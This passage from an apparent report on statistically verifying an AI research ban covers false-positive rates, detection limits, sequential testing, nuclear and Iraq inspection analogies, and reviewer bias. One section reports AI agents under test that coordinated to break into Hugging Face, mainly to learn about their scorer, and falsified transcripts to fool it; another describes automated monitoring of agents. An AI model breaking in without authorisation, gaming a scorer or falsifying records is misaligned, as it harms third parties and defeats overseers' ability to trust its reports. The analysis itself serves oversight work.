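Other researchers thought this kind of arithmetic gave a wrong picture of how a real system would work. David Jensen, Matthew Rattigan and Hannah Blau had responded to an earlier version of it in *Information Awareness* (2003). They wrote that the critics imagined a single test applied once to each person separately, while a realistic system would rank people, use the links between them, and collect more data on those who ranked highly before testing them again. The lawyer K. A. Taipale made much the same objection.

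In the worked case, suppose a quick screen flags 1% of innocent groups and 95% of restricted projects, and a closer review of the flagged groups has the same error rates. Together, the two steps flag about one innocent group a month and 90% of restricted projects, so precision rises from about 1% to 47%. This gain requires the two steps to make unrelated mistakes. If the closer review also wrongly flags half of the migration teams that the screen flagged, 50 innocent groups remain and precision is below 2%. The closer review therefore has to use different evidence, such as the code itself or an interview, because reading the same job records more carefully will tend to repeat the screen's mistakes.

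A verifier would have some advantages over investigators searching for terrorists. It would search thousands of groups instead of hundreds of millions of people, the agreement would define what is forbidden, and logs from before a ban would contain real examples of the research. But the difficulty Jonas and Harper stressed would remain, because there would be few or no confirmed cases of an operator hiding such work. Their alternative also applies here. A whistleblower's tip naming one team would let the verifier start from a handful of groups, where even a 1% false-positive rate would rarely cause a false alarm.

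### What linking saves

Linking jobs into groups reduces the number of tests and lets weak evidence from many jobs accumulate. In the previous section's example, where each job in a restricted project scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, a project of n independent jobs scores on average 0.3√n standard deviations above innocent groups.

Suppose the verifier will accept a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month. With 10,000 groups, its threshold for flagging a group must be 4.42 standard deviations above the innocent average. With a million groups, the threshold is 5.33. The verifier will catch a project 90% of the time if the project's average score is 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold. That takes (4.42 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.3², or about 361 jobs, in the smaller log and about 486 in the larger one. A log with 100 times as many groups requires only about a third more jobs, because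 the chance that an innocent group exceeds the threshold falls very quickly as the threshold rises.

This calculation assumes a normal distribution and independent jobs. If the jobs had the correlation of 0.1 discussed earlier, the project's group could never average more than 0.95 above innocent groups, so no number of jobs would be enough to reach the threshold.

The project in the worked case has only 60 jobs. At 0.3 per job, its group would average 2.3, and the verifier would catch it about 2% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time, each job would have to average about 0.74. If the linking step split the project into four groups of 15, the jobs in any one group would have to average about 1.47 for the verifier to catch that group 90% of the time.

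If the verifier cannot link the jobs and has only a million separate scores, 60 of them from the project, it could still test whether the log contains more high scores than chance would produce. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) states how large the shift in the project's scores must be before any method can detect such an excess. This threshold is called the Ingster-Donoho-Jin detection boundary, after the three people who established it.

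To derive it, let N be the number of records and N^(−β) the project's share of them, so a larger β means a rarer project. Each project record is shifted by √(2r ln N), so a larger r means a stronger signal. The verifier counts the records above a cutoff of √(2q ln N). The counts below leave out small factors that do not matter when N is very large.

1. About N^(1−q) innocent records exceed the cutoff, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks as e^(−t²/2) at a cutoff t.
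2. Chance alone makes this number vary by about its square root, N^((1−q)/2).
3. The project has N^(1−β) records, and if the cutoff is above the shift, about N^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) of them exceed it.
4. The excess shows up if the number in step 3 is larger than the variation in step 2, which means 1 − β − (√q − √r)² > (1 − q) ÷ 2.

The best choice is q = 4r, which puts the cutoff at twice the shift. The condition then simplifies to β < ½ + r. This formula holds for r up to ¼. Above that, the best cutoff would be higher than any score that innocent records are likely to reach, so a different formula applies.

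For 60 records in a million, β = ln(1,000,000 ÷ 60) ÷ ln(1,000,000), or about 0.704. The smallest detectable r is therefore 0.204, which corresponds to a shift of √(2 × 0.204 × 13.8), or about 2.37 standard deviations per job. That is more than three times the shift needed to detect the linked group.

Even 2.37 is optimistic, because the theory describes the limit of large N. In a log of a million jobs, the best cutoff for a shift of 2.37 would be 4.74. About one innocent record would exceed it by chance, and the project would add half a record on average, too few to notice. With a shift of 3, the project would add about four records above a cutoff of 4.5, where 3.4 innocent ones are expected, and a verifier might begin to notice.

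Detecting that a project exists is also easier than identifying its jobs. Suppose the verifier wants a list that contains half the project's jobs and in which three out of four entries are correct. It can accept only about ten innocent records in a million, so the cutoff score is 4.26, and the project's jobs must average that score for half of them to pass.

| What the verifier wants to do with a 60-job project | Average score needed per job |
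|---|---|
| Catch the project as one correctly linked group, 90% of the time | 0.74 |
| Detect an excess of high scores among a million unlinked jobs (theoretical limit) | 2.37 |
| List half the jobs without linking, with three out of four entries correct | 4.26 |

Some methods detect an excess of significant results without identifying which records caused it. The best known is higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin (2015) explain in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* with an example from the statistician John Tukey. A scientist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's higher criticism measures how many standard deviations the number of significant results is above the number expected by chance, which gives the scientist a score of −0.43. Donoho and Jin's version calculates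 this score at many significance levels and takes the highest. It reaches the detection boundary without the user having to know how many records are unusual or how unusual they are.

In a simulation of a million tests, 1,000 of which had a shift of 2, the scores were well above those from pure chance. But the project in the worked case has only 60 unusual records. A high score would also show only that the month's log looks strange, which a new generation of chips could cause as easily as a prohibited project. It could justify a request for more detailed records, but not an accusation against any team.

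### Corrections and what they cost

The simplest correction for testing many groups is the Bonferroni correction, in which the verifier divides the chance of any false alarm it will accept by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over 10,000 groups, it allows each group a false alarm chance of 5 in a million, which is where the threshold of 4.42 came from. The correction works even if the groups are not independent.

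Its price is missed projects. Take a project whose group averages 3.6 standard deviations above innocent ones, enough for a 1% false-positive rate and 90% detection. Raising the threshold without improving the evidence has these effects:

| False-positive rate | Threshold | Average false alarms a month | Share of such projects caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
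| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 1 | 46% | 31% |
| 5 in a million | 4.42 | 0.05 | 21% | 81% |

Most flags in the bottom row are right, but the verifier misses four out of five projects. To keep 90% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, as the earlier table on log size assumed, the project's group would have to average 5.0, so the verifier would need better evidence as well as a higher threshold.

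By comparison, adding a few descriptions raises the threshold only slightly. The verifier might want one for each of the three paths set out earlier and one for projects that skip steps. Using four descriptions means running 40,000 tests, which raises the threshold from 4.42 to 4.71.

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict correction that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false. The verifier calculates each group's p-value, the chance that an innocent group would score at least as high, and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. To keep the expected false share to at most 5%, it finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i ÷ 10,000 and flags every group up to that rank.

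With one restricted project a month, this hardly helps, because the top-ranked group has to meet the same limit as under Bonferroni's correction, 5 in a million, unless several groups score highly together. If 100 of the 10,000 groups were restricted projects, the procedure would flag about 60 groups, of which about 57 would be real, and would catch 57% of the projects instead of the 21% caught under Bonferroni's correction. So it would suit a verifier who expected widespread cheating. But it limits only the average share of flags that are false, and the accuracy of the other 57 flags would not help an operator accused by one of the three false ones.

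### Looking again every month

A verifier would test each operator repeatedly. If it tests one operator once a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 months is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, assuming each test uses new data. If each test instead uses all the evidence gathered so far on that operator, successive results are correlated and the chance rises more slowly. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that it reaches 14% after five tests and 32% after fifty. Without a correction, it approaches 100% as testing continues.

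Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The inspector multiplies likelihood ratios as the evidence arrives and stops when the product passes an upper limit or falls below a lower one. A related result by Jean Ville shows that the chance of an innocent group's likelihood ratio ever reaching 1 ÷ α is at most α, however many times the verifier looks.

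To keep the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 groups at 5%, α must be 5 in a million and the likelihood ratio must reach 200,000. The five indicators in the worked case reached only 720, before any allowance for overlap between them. Bayes' rule gives nearly the same answer. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a ratio of 200,000 raises the odds to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

Ville's guarantee depends only on the verifier's estimate of how often innocent groups produce the evidence. A poor estimate of how restricted projects behave makes the test less likely to catch them but causes no extra false alarms. This suits a verifier because nearly all the work it can observe is innocent. The guarantee fails if the verifier redraws its groups each month until one has a high ratio.

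Nuclear inspectors have the most developed methods for a violator who moves slowly. At a plant that handles plutonium in bulk, they compare what should be there with what is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

A plant's measured plutonium balance is rarely zero, even when none has been diverted, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it usually aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a plant reprocesses 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures the yearly balance with a standard deviation of 1% of that amount, or 80 kilograms, a yearly test would meet those aims only for a loss of at least about 234 kilograms, enough for 29 bombs. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made this argument in 1990 about the large plants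 then planned.

Inspectors can draw up a balance each month instead. If the error scales with the amount of material, one month's standard deviation is about 7 kilograms. Twelve tests a year at 5% each would give a plant with no theft a 46% chance of a false alarm, so the monthly tests need a higher alarm threshold, but they could still detect a sudden loss of about 26 kilograms. They are much worse at detecting a thief who takes a little each month. An instrument that always reads slightly wrong shifts every balance in the same direction, which can mask a steady theft all year.

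Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech showed in 1981 that if the thief picks the schedule that is hardest to detect, dividing the year into shorter periods does not improve the chance of detecting the total loss. The best test for the total loss is one balance for the whole year. Shorter periods can reveal a theft sooner, which also matters because a state could turn stolen plutonium into a weapon within weeks.

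Safeguards statisticians therefore combine tests. One looks for a large loss in a single period. Another uses the cumulative sum that E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds each period's measured loss, minus a small allowance, to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, so a run of small losses builds up while random errors mostly cancel. Together, the tests have to stay within a single limit on false alarms. Successive balances also share a stock measurement, so an error that makes one balance too high makes the next too low, and statisticians adjust for this before testing.

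The same trade-off would apply to job logs. Suppose the project with 361 jobs spreads them evenly over a year, about 30 a month. Each month's group of jobs would average only 1.6 standard deviations above innocent groups, and the verifier would have about a 3% chance of flagging the project at any point in the year. Combining all twelve months would raise the chance to 90%, but only after the project had finished. The verifier would also have to keep and link a year of records, which would add to the loss of privacy described earlier.

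Plutonium accounting also has a fixed baseline that job logs lack. Plutonium that enters a plant must either leave it or still be there, so an honest plant's balance should be close to zero, and inspectors can calculate how far measurement errors will move it. No similar rule determines how many training runs an honest maintenance team should need. The verifier can learn the normal amount only by observation, so if an operator cheated steadily from the beginning, its cheating would look normal.

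### Measuring a false-positive rate

All these methods assume that the verifier knows how often innocent groups reach a given score, and estimating very small rates takes a lot of data. If a test raises no alarms in n independent innocent groups, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1÷n), which is close to 3 ÷ n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 innocent groups without an alarm, or three months of logs in the worked case. If one alarm occurs, it takes about 47,000 groups. Showing that a rate is below 5 in a million, the allowance under Bonferroni's correction, takes 600,000 groups without an alarm, or five years of logs.

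The real requirement is probably higher, because many groups recur every month as the same nightly tests and the same migration produce nearly the same jobs. If all 10,000 groups in the worked case were repeats, three months of logs would hold only 10,000 independent tests, and the bound would be 3 in 10,000. A method that raised no alarms could also be missing restricted projects. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, three months of logs should contain about three such projects, and the method would have missed all of them.

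Published tests of detectors are much smaller. Canale and Soulis, whose tool looks for unapproved AI agents on office computers, ran it on nine harmless workloads in November 2026 and got no false alarms. By the formula above, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%. They ran each workload five times, but repeated runs of the same workload are not independent tests. If all 45 runs were independent, the bound would be about 6%.

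One of the nine was also not a fair test. An earlier version of the tool had flagged it because an ordinary script had inherited a setting that pointed to an AI service, and Canale and Soulis then changed the rule. With the remaining eight tests, the bound is 31%. The rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin in the same test. They also flagged a routine software installation, and one of them flagged a widely used code editor on the workstation itself.

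Canale and Soulis recommend a field study in which the tool runs silently for a few weeks and reports only totals. A verifier could likewise run its method for some months before anyone acted on a flag. The inspectors would still have to investigate the flagged groups to tell false alarms from real projects, and check some unflagged groups to learn what the method missed.

Calculating the false-alarm rate from theory is quicker but less safe. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients. When they assumed that scores for genes unrelated to the type of disease followed a normal distribution, the chance of getting their result by accident was about 1 in 20,000. When they instead shuffled the data to destroy any real pattern, it was about 1 in 100. The result was still significant, but the estimated chance of error was 200 times higher. A verifier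 who set a threshold at 5 in a million would rely on the extreme tail of the distribution, where such assumptions are least reliable.

### The cost of reading the alerts

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two attacks, each leaving ten records. Even if a detector caught every malicious record and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does, and he doubted that real systems could get that rate low enough.

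Banks have had this problem for decades because the law requires them to look for money laundering. The Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, roughly one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of those reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held at every bank, about one alert in 600 led to follow-up. The institute wanted lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so these figures probably understate how useful the alerts were. Still, the 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on this work, which shows how much labor a system can require when missing a case is punished more heavily than raising a false alarm.

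In the worked case, a 1% rate produces 100 false alarms, which would occupy ten inspectors full-time if each took an inspector two days to clear. A log with a hundred times as many groups would need 1,000 inspectors, so the verifier would have to use AI systems for most of the reading. AI companies already review their own agents this way. Anthropic's reviewing system, described earlier, sends humans only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts it flags.

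OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varies considerably between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to larger AI investigators, which use more computing power. False alarms can also interrupt work, because OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false.

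A verifier reading finished jobs would not have to work at that speed, and could need a quite different amount of computation. If reading a job did take 20% of the computation that produced it, reading the whole log would use a fifth of the operator's computing capacity. Reading only the 1% of groups flagged by a screen that takes little computation would use about 0.2%, if flagged jobs were of typical size. The screen could run on the records alone, without the code or the agents' notes, but the verifier would not look more closely at any project the screen missed.

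## Testing innocent explanations

The group of 60 jobs is probably innocent even after the method flags it, because about 14 innocent groups show the same five signs for every restricted project that does. Before concluding that the group is a restricted project, the verifier should work out what innocent work could produce those signs and look for records that would distinguish that work from a restricted project.

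### Three innocent explanations for the 60 jobs

The operator may have installed new chips and run regression tests on them. Such tests might train small models at several sizes, because some faults appear only when many chips work together. The engineers would then delete the models because nobody needs them.

The jobs may instead belong to a safety study of how a hazard, such as skill at writing malicious code, grows with model size. Researchers would train models of several sizes with a known method, measure the hazard in each, and delete models that nobody should use. Because the method is not new, the study would not break a ban on new pre-training methods. But an operator permitted only to serve and maintain existing models might have to explain why it trained new ones.

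Several teams may also have used one shared tool for unrelated purposes. In that case, the linking step wrongly grouped their jobs, and there is no project.

Each explanation predicts records that a restricted project would not normally leave.

| Explanation | Record that should exist | Why a restricted project would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests after a hardware change | Pairs of jobs that run identical code and settings on the old and new chips, soon after the new chips arrived | Its members change the method between runs and have no reason to repeat each run on old chips |
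| Safety study | Results of the same hazard test at every model size, and a plan that predates the first run | Its members can judge a training method from loss curves, without testing for hazards |
| Several teams with one tool | A separate request behind each team's work, and jobs outside the group that use the same code branch | The accounts share one task, and nobody outside the project uses a hidden branch |

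The best records for testing an explanation come from outside the job log. A chip supplier, for example, keeps its own copy of a delivery note, so the operator could not easily invent one later. The verifier should also check how many of the jobs an explanation covers. If paired runs on old and new chips account for 35 of 60 jobs, the other 25 still need an explanation, because a team could run a restricted project alongside a genuine hardware migration.

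### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for weighing several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), and the US National Academies describe it as perhaps the best known of the structured techniques that analysts learn. Heuer's complaint was that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. Much of the evidence usually does, but it would support other answers too. His procedure has eight steps:

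1. List every reasonable hypothesis, with the help of people from different backgrounds. Keep any that nobody has disproved, however unlikely it seems.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including the analysts' own assumptions and anything that should be present but is missing.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each hypothesis.
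4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few pieces of evidence on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
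8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion was mistaken.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important. He compared evidence that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not with what. The table below applies the third step to the five indicators in the worked case, and its entries are judgements rather than data.

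| Indicator | Restricted project | Regression tests | Safety study | Shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training code at rising model sizes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A job compares loss curves across sizes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Unreleased code branch under unrelated labels | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| No permitted product uses the outputs | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
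| Someone deletes the checkpoints | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

A safety team would have no obvious reason to label training runs as data cleaning, and unrelated teams would be unlikely to compare one another's loss curves. But nothing in the table distinguishes a restricted project from regression tests. The five indicators had a combined likelihood ratio of 720 because the comparison was with innocent groups in general, most of which look nothing like this one. If the comparison were with a team testing new chips, the ratio could be close to 1. The verifier should therefore first ask for the paired runs on old and new chips.

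In the table, nothing counts against either a restricted project or regression tests, so Heuer's fifth step treats them as about equally likely, even though hardware tests may be far more common. The analysts could add the base rate as another row, but a simple mark cannot express a difference of 100 to 1. Heuer also allowed analysts to replace the marks with estimates of how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. A verifier can then use those estimates in Bayes' rule as before, with several innocent hypotheses instead of one.

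Heuer also warned that analysts should not dismiss deception merely because they see no sign of it. A violator may shape the records to fit an innocent explanation, but a verifier that never ruled this out could never clear anyone. Heuer sensibly allows analysts to reject the deception hypothesis after a systematic search has found no evidence of it.

The evidence that the whole procedure improves judgement is weak. According to Dhami et al. (2019), many people blame confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, for intelligence failures such as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Intelligence agencies adopted techniques like Heuer's to counter it. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) describes an early test, reported in a January 2000 paper, in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less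 formal approaches and found it had significant advantages.

Later experiments have been less favourable. Taken together, six experiments show little or no overall benefit to judgement, and possibly some harm, although parts of the procedure may help. In one, analysts who had just learned the method were better than untrained colleagues at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, helped far more, cutting the average error by 61%.

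A verifier could use the list of rival explanations to decide which records to request, but base the final probability on calculation and the average of several independent estimates.

### How inspectors tested Iraq's explanation for its growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq maintained that its biological work had been a small military research programme with ten staff. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, one early report concluded that the inspectors already knew everything about it.

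The inspectors then added up Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use them to diagnose infections, so buying them is ordinary. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) reports that a state import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. The inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, and 17 tonnes were missing.

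Iraq replied that the order had been a one-off mistake on behalf of hospitals. It claimed that the missing 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed both the media and the paperwork in 1991. The inspectors compared this account with other things that should have been true if it were correct:

- Opened media spoil quickly, so hospitals normally receive packages of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
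- The order left out the types that hospitals use most. The types it included were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism.
- The health ministry went on buying small packages through its own import office. A few months after the agency bought 2¼ tonnes of two media, the ministry bought a few kilograms of the same two.
- Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and the inspectors found further supplies in large packages, so the 1988 order was not a one-off.
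- By Iraq's account, no media had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost theirs, although tonnes in good condition were available.

Iraq also produced paperwork to prove the deliveries and later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents. The Spokesman-Review (1995), an American newspaper, quoted UN officials who called Iraq's excuses "lame" and "a joke".

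The inspectors formally concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to make biological weapons. They had evidence besides the growth media. Iraq had bought a dryer that produced particles of a size suited to spreading bacteria as a weapon. It had also fitted expensive air filters at Al Hakam, which it described as an animal-feed plant, and falsified purchase documents for equipment there.

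Iraq admitted to an offensive programme on 1 July 1995 but denied having put any agent into weapons. In August, General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The inspectors' October report, another United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), also gives Iraq's new production figures for Al Hakam in 1990, which were about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax. The inspectors had not yet verified these figures.

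The gap in the import records was therefore strong evidence that something was wrong, but it was not enough by itself to bring about Iraq's admission. Iraq had also tied disclosure to the prospect of relief from sanctions, and the full extent of the programme emerged only after the general left. Even then, the inspectors never reconciled the accounts. In January 1999 they told the United Nations that they could not compare what Iraq had acquired with what it had used, because they had no firm figure for either.

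A verifier could try the same method on job logs by adding up the computation used by all jobs labelled as benchmarks and comparing the total with what maintenance needs. As explained earlier, nobody has a reliable figure for that need, so only a very large gap would be useful evidence. Iraq's gap was so large that even if hospitals had needed ten times the estimated amount, the 1988 purchase would still have been a 20-year supply of a product that kept for five years at most. A benchmarking total 50% higher than expected could just mean that the estimate was poor.

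### Why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let outside investigators examine what the agents had done and why. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

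Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' sessions, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. They also had to ask for data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions.

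The agents might have joined the attack to get solutions to their test tasks, information about the scorer (the program that marks the test), or wider access to computers and passwords. They might also have joined because other agents asked them to. The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model tag the reasons in each one's chain of thought, allowing more than one reason per agent.

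| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts barely separate the two leading explanations, because most agents mentioned both. When the AI model picked one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

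METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer, not stealing answers. The agents' beliefs about their tasks support this. Many were already very confident that the tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a real solution. They had also worked out the answers that the test expected, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to them, but details of the scorer would have helped. In Heuer's terms, this evidence counts against the hypothesis that the agents mainly wanted to steal answers, whereas their searches of Hugging Face's data fit both hypotheses.

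The investigators were only moderately confident. They did not have time to check the tags carefully. They also thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something interesting. The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and said they understood this incident less well than simpler ones they could examine by hand.

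A verifier checking a research ban would usually have weaker evidence of purpose than the investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning. A job log might contain only labels, and a human team could discuss its aims without leaving a record.

### When missing records and false explanations count as evidence

A missing record is evidence against an operator only if an innocent team would probably have kept it. Suppose the three innocent explanations cover all 14 innocent groups, and a restricted project never has a record that would confirm any of these explanations. If the verifier looks for such records for one group and finds none, the probability that the group is restricted depends on how reliably innocent teams keep them.

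| Share of innocent teams that keep the record | Innocent groups left for each restricted one | Probability that the group is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 42% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 88% |

Before treating a missing record as evidence, the verifier should measure the operator's usual record-keeping, for example by requesting the same kind of record for 100 ordinary migrations. If the operator deletes all such records after 90 days, the absence of an older one has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence either way. Missing records are more suspicious when only those that would have settled the question are gone. In Iraq's account, for example, the growth media had gone only to regions where riots later destroyed the proof.

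The Hugging Face investigation shows how to measure a gap in a set of transcripts. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 messages they drew at random, 15 concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to agents in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts found with a simpler, broader search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced all but one to an agent in the enlarged set. The original gap came from the way OpenAI had selected the transcripts, and METR described the company as very forthcoming.

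A verifier could draw a random sample of an operator's stored files and check whether each one came from a logged job. If the flagged group had many more untraceable files than other groups, the difference would be evidence, though the method used to link files to jobs or a faulty machine might also explain it.

A falsified record does not by itself show what somebody was hiding. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automatic scorer, though the changes look like an attempt to deceive human investigators. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, but could not rule out having missed better-hidden attempts.

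The same is true of false explanations. An innocent team might lie to protect a trade secret, or to hide a security failure or an employee's use of the company's chips for a private project. Suppose 60% of restricted projects and 5% of innocent groups would give an explanation that the records contradict. The likelihood ratio would be 12, raising the probability in the worked case from 6.7% to 46%. If worries about trade secrets led 20% of innocent groups to do the same, the ratio would fall to 3 and the probability to 18%.

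The verifier also has to separate lies from mistakes. An engineer who misremembers which chips a test used will probably accept the correction when shown the record. An operator is more suspicious if it changes its story whenever new evidence appears and each time admits only what the verifier can already prove. Iraq acknowledged buying four container-filling machines only after the inspectors confronted it with evidence. It then claimed bombing had destroyed them, although it had earlier said it lost no equipment at that site.

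Iraq also shows the danger of reading too much into such behaviour. In 1991 it destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and then could not document what it had done. It also made false claims. For example, it declared 89 destroyed missiles instead of the real 83 to hide that it had been making its own missile engines. By 2002, American and British officials treated the remaining gaps as a sign that Iraq still had banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched extensively and found no stockpiles. Most of the undocumented weapons were gone, as Iraq had claimed. Its earlier lies were a good reason to doubt its word, but the missing records were consistent with either a hidden stockpile or a destroyed one.

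### Safeguards against the reviewers' own expectations

Reviewers who know that a computer has flagged a group of jobs may see guilt in ordinary records. In 2006, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The researchers said that the prints came from a well-known case of mistaken identity, and four of the five examiners changed their judgement.

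In a *blind review*, reviewers would see the job records without the group's score, the operator's name or the reason for the flag. A staff member who takes no part in the judgement would prepare the files. The reviewers would record a first opinion before reading the operator's explanation. They might still recognise the operator from its code, so blinding would reduce bias but not eliminate it.

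The verifier should also mix flagged groups with groups known to be innocent, such as migrations where inspectors saw the new chips arrive. Otherwise, nobody can tell how often reviewers mistake innocent work for restricted work. Suppose the reviewers call 5 of 100 innocent groups restricted and correctly identify 16 of 20 planted test projects. A verdict of "restricted" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, which would raise the probability in the worked case to about 54%.

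That figure holds only if the innocent groups show the same five indicators as the flagged one. Reviewers can easily clear a routine nightly test, so a sample of such tests would overstate their accuracy. If the reviewers wrongly condemned 25% of innocent groups that did share the indicators, the ratio would be 3.2 and the probability about 19%. Using groups that share the indicators also prevents double counting, because the ratio then measures only the evidence the review adds beyond them.

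AI reviewers need the same checks. The Hugging Face investigators found that their AI reviewer often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The reviewers were copies of the same model, so their agreement added little. The investigators could have measured how often the model excused deception by planting examples of it among the files.

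The verifier can also assign a team to argue the innocent case, with the same access and time as the team arguing that the group of jobs is a project. Heuer noted that less likely hypotheses usually need more work, because the favourite builds on what analysts already think. But people who argue a position only because they were told to may not be very effective. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter found more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate. The team should therefore include engineers who have run hardware migrations or safety studies and could believe the innocent explanation.

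Finally, the operator needs a chance to answer, because it knows things that outsiders cannot learn from records. The Hugging Face investigators at first thought one recurring label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name.

An operator should be able to answer the findings but not edit them. OpenAI commented on several drafts of the investigators' report and could remove any non-public information. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. A treaty body with a legal right to inspect would depend less on an operator's goodwill.

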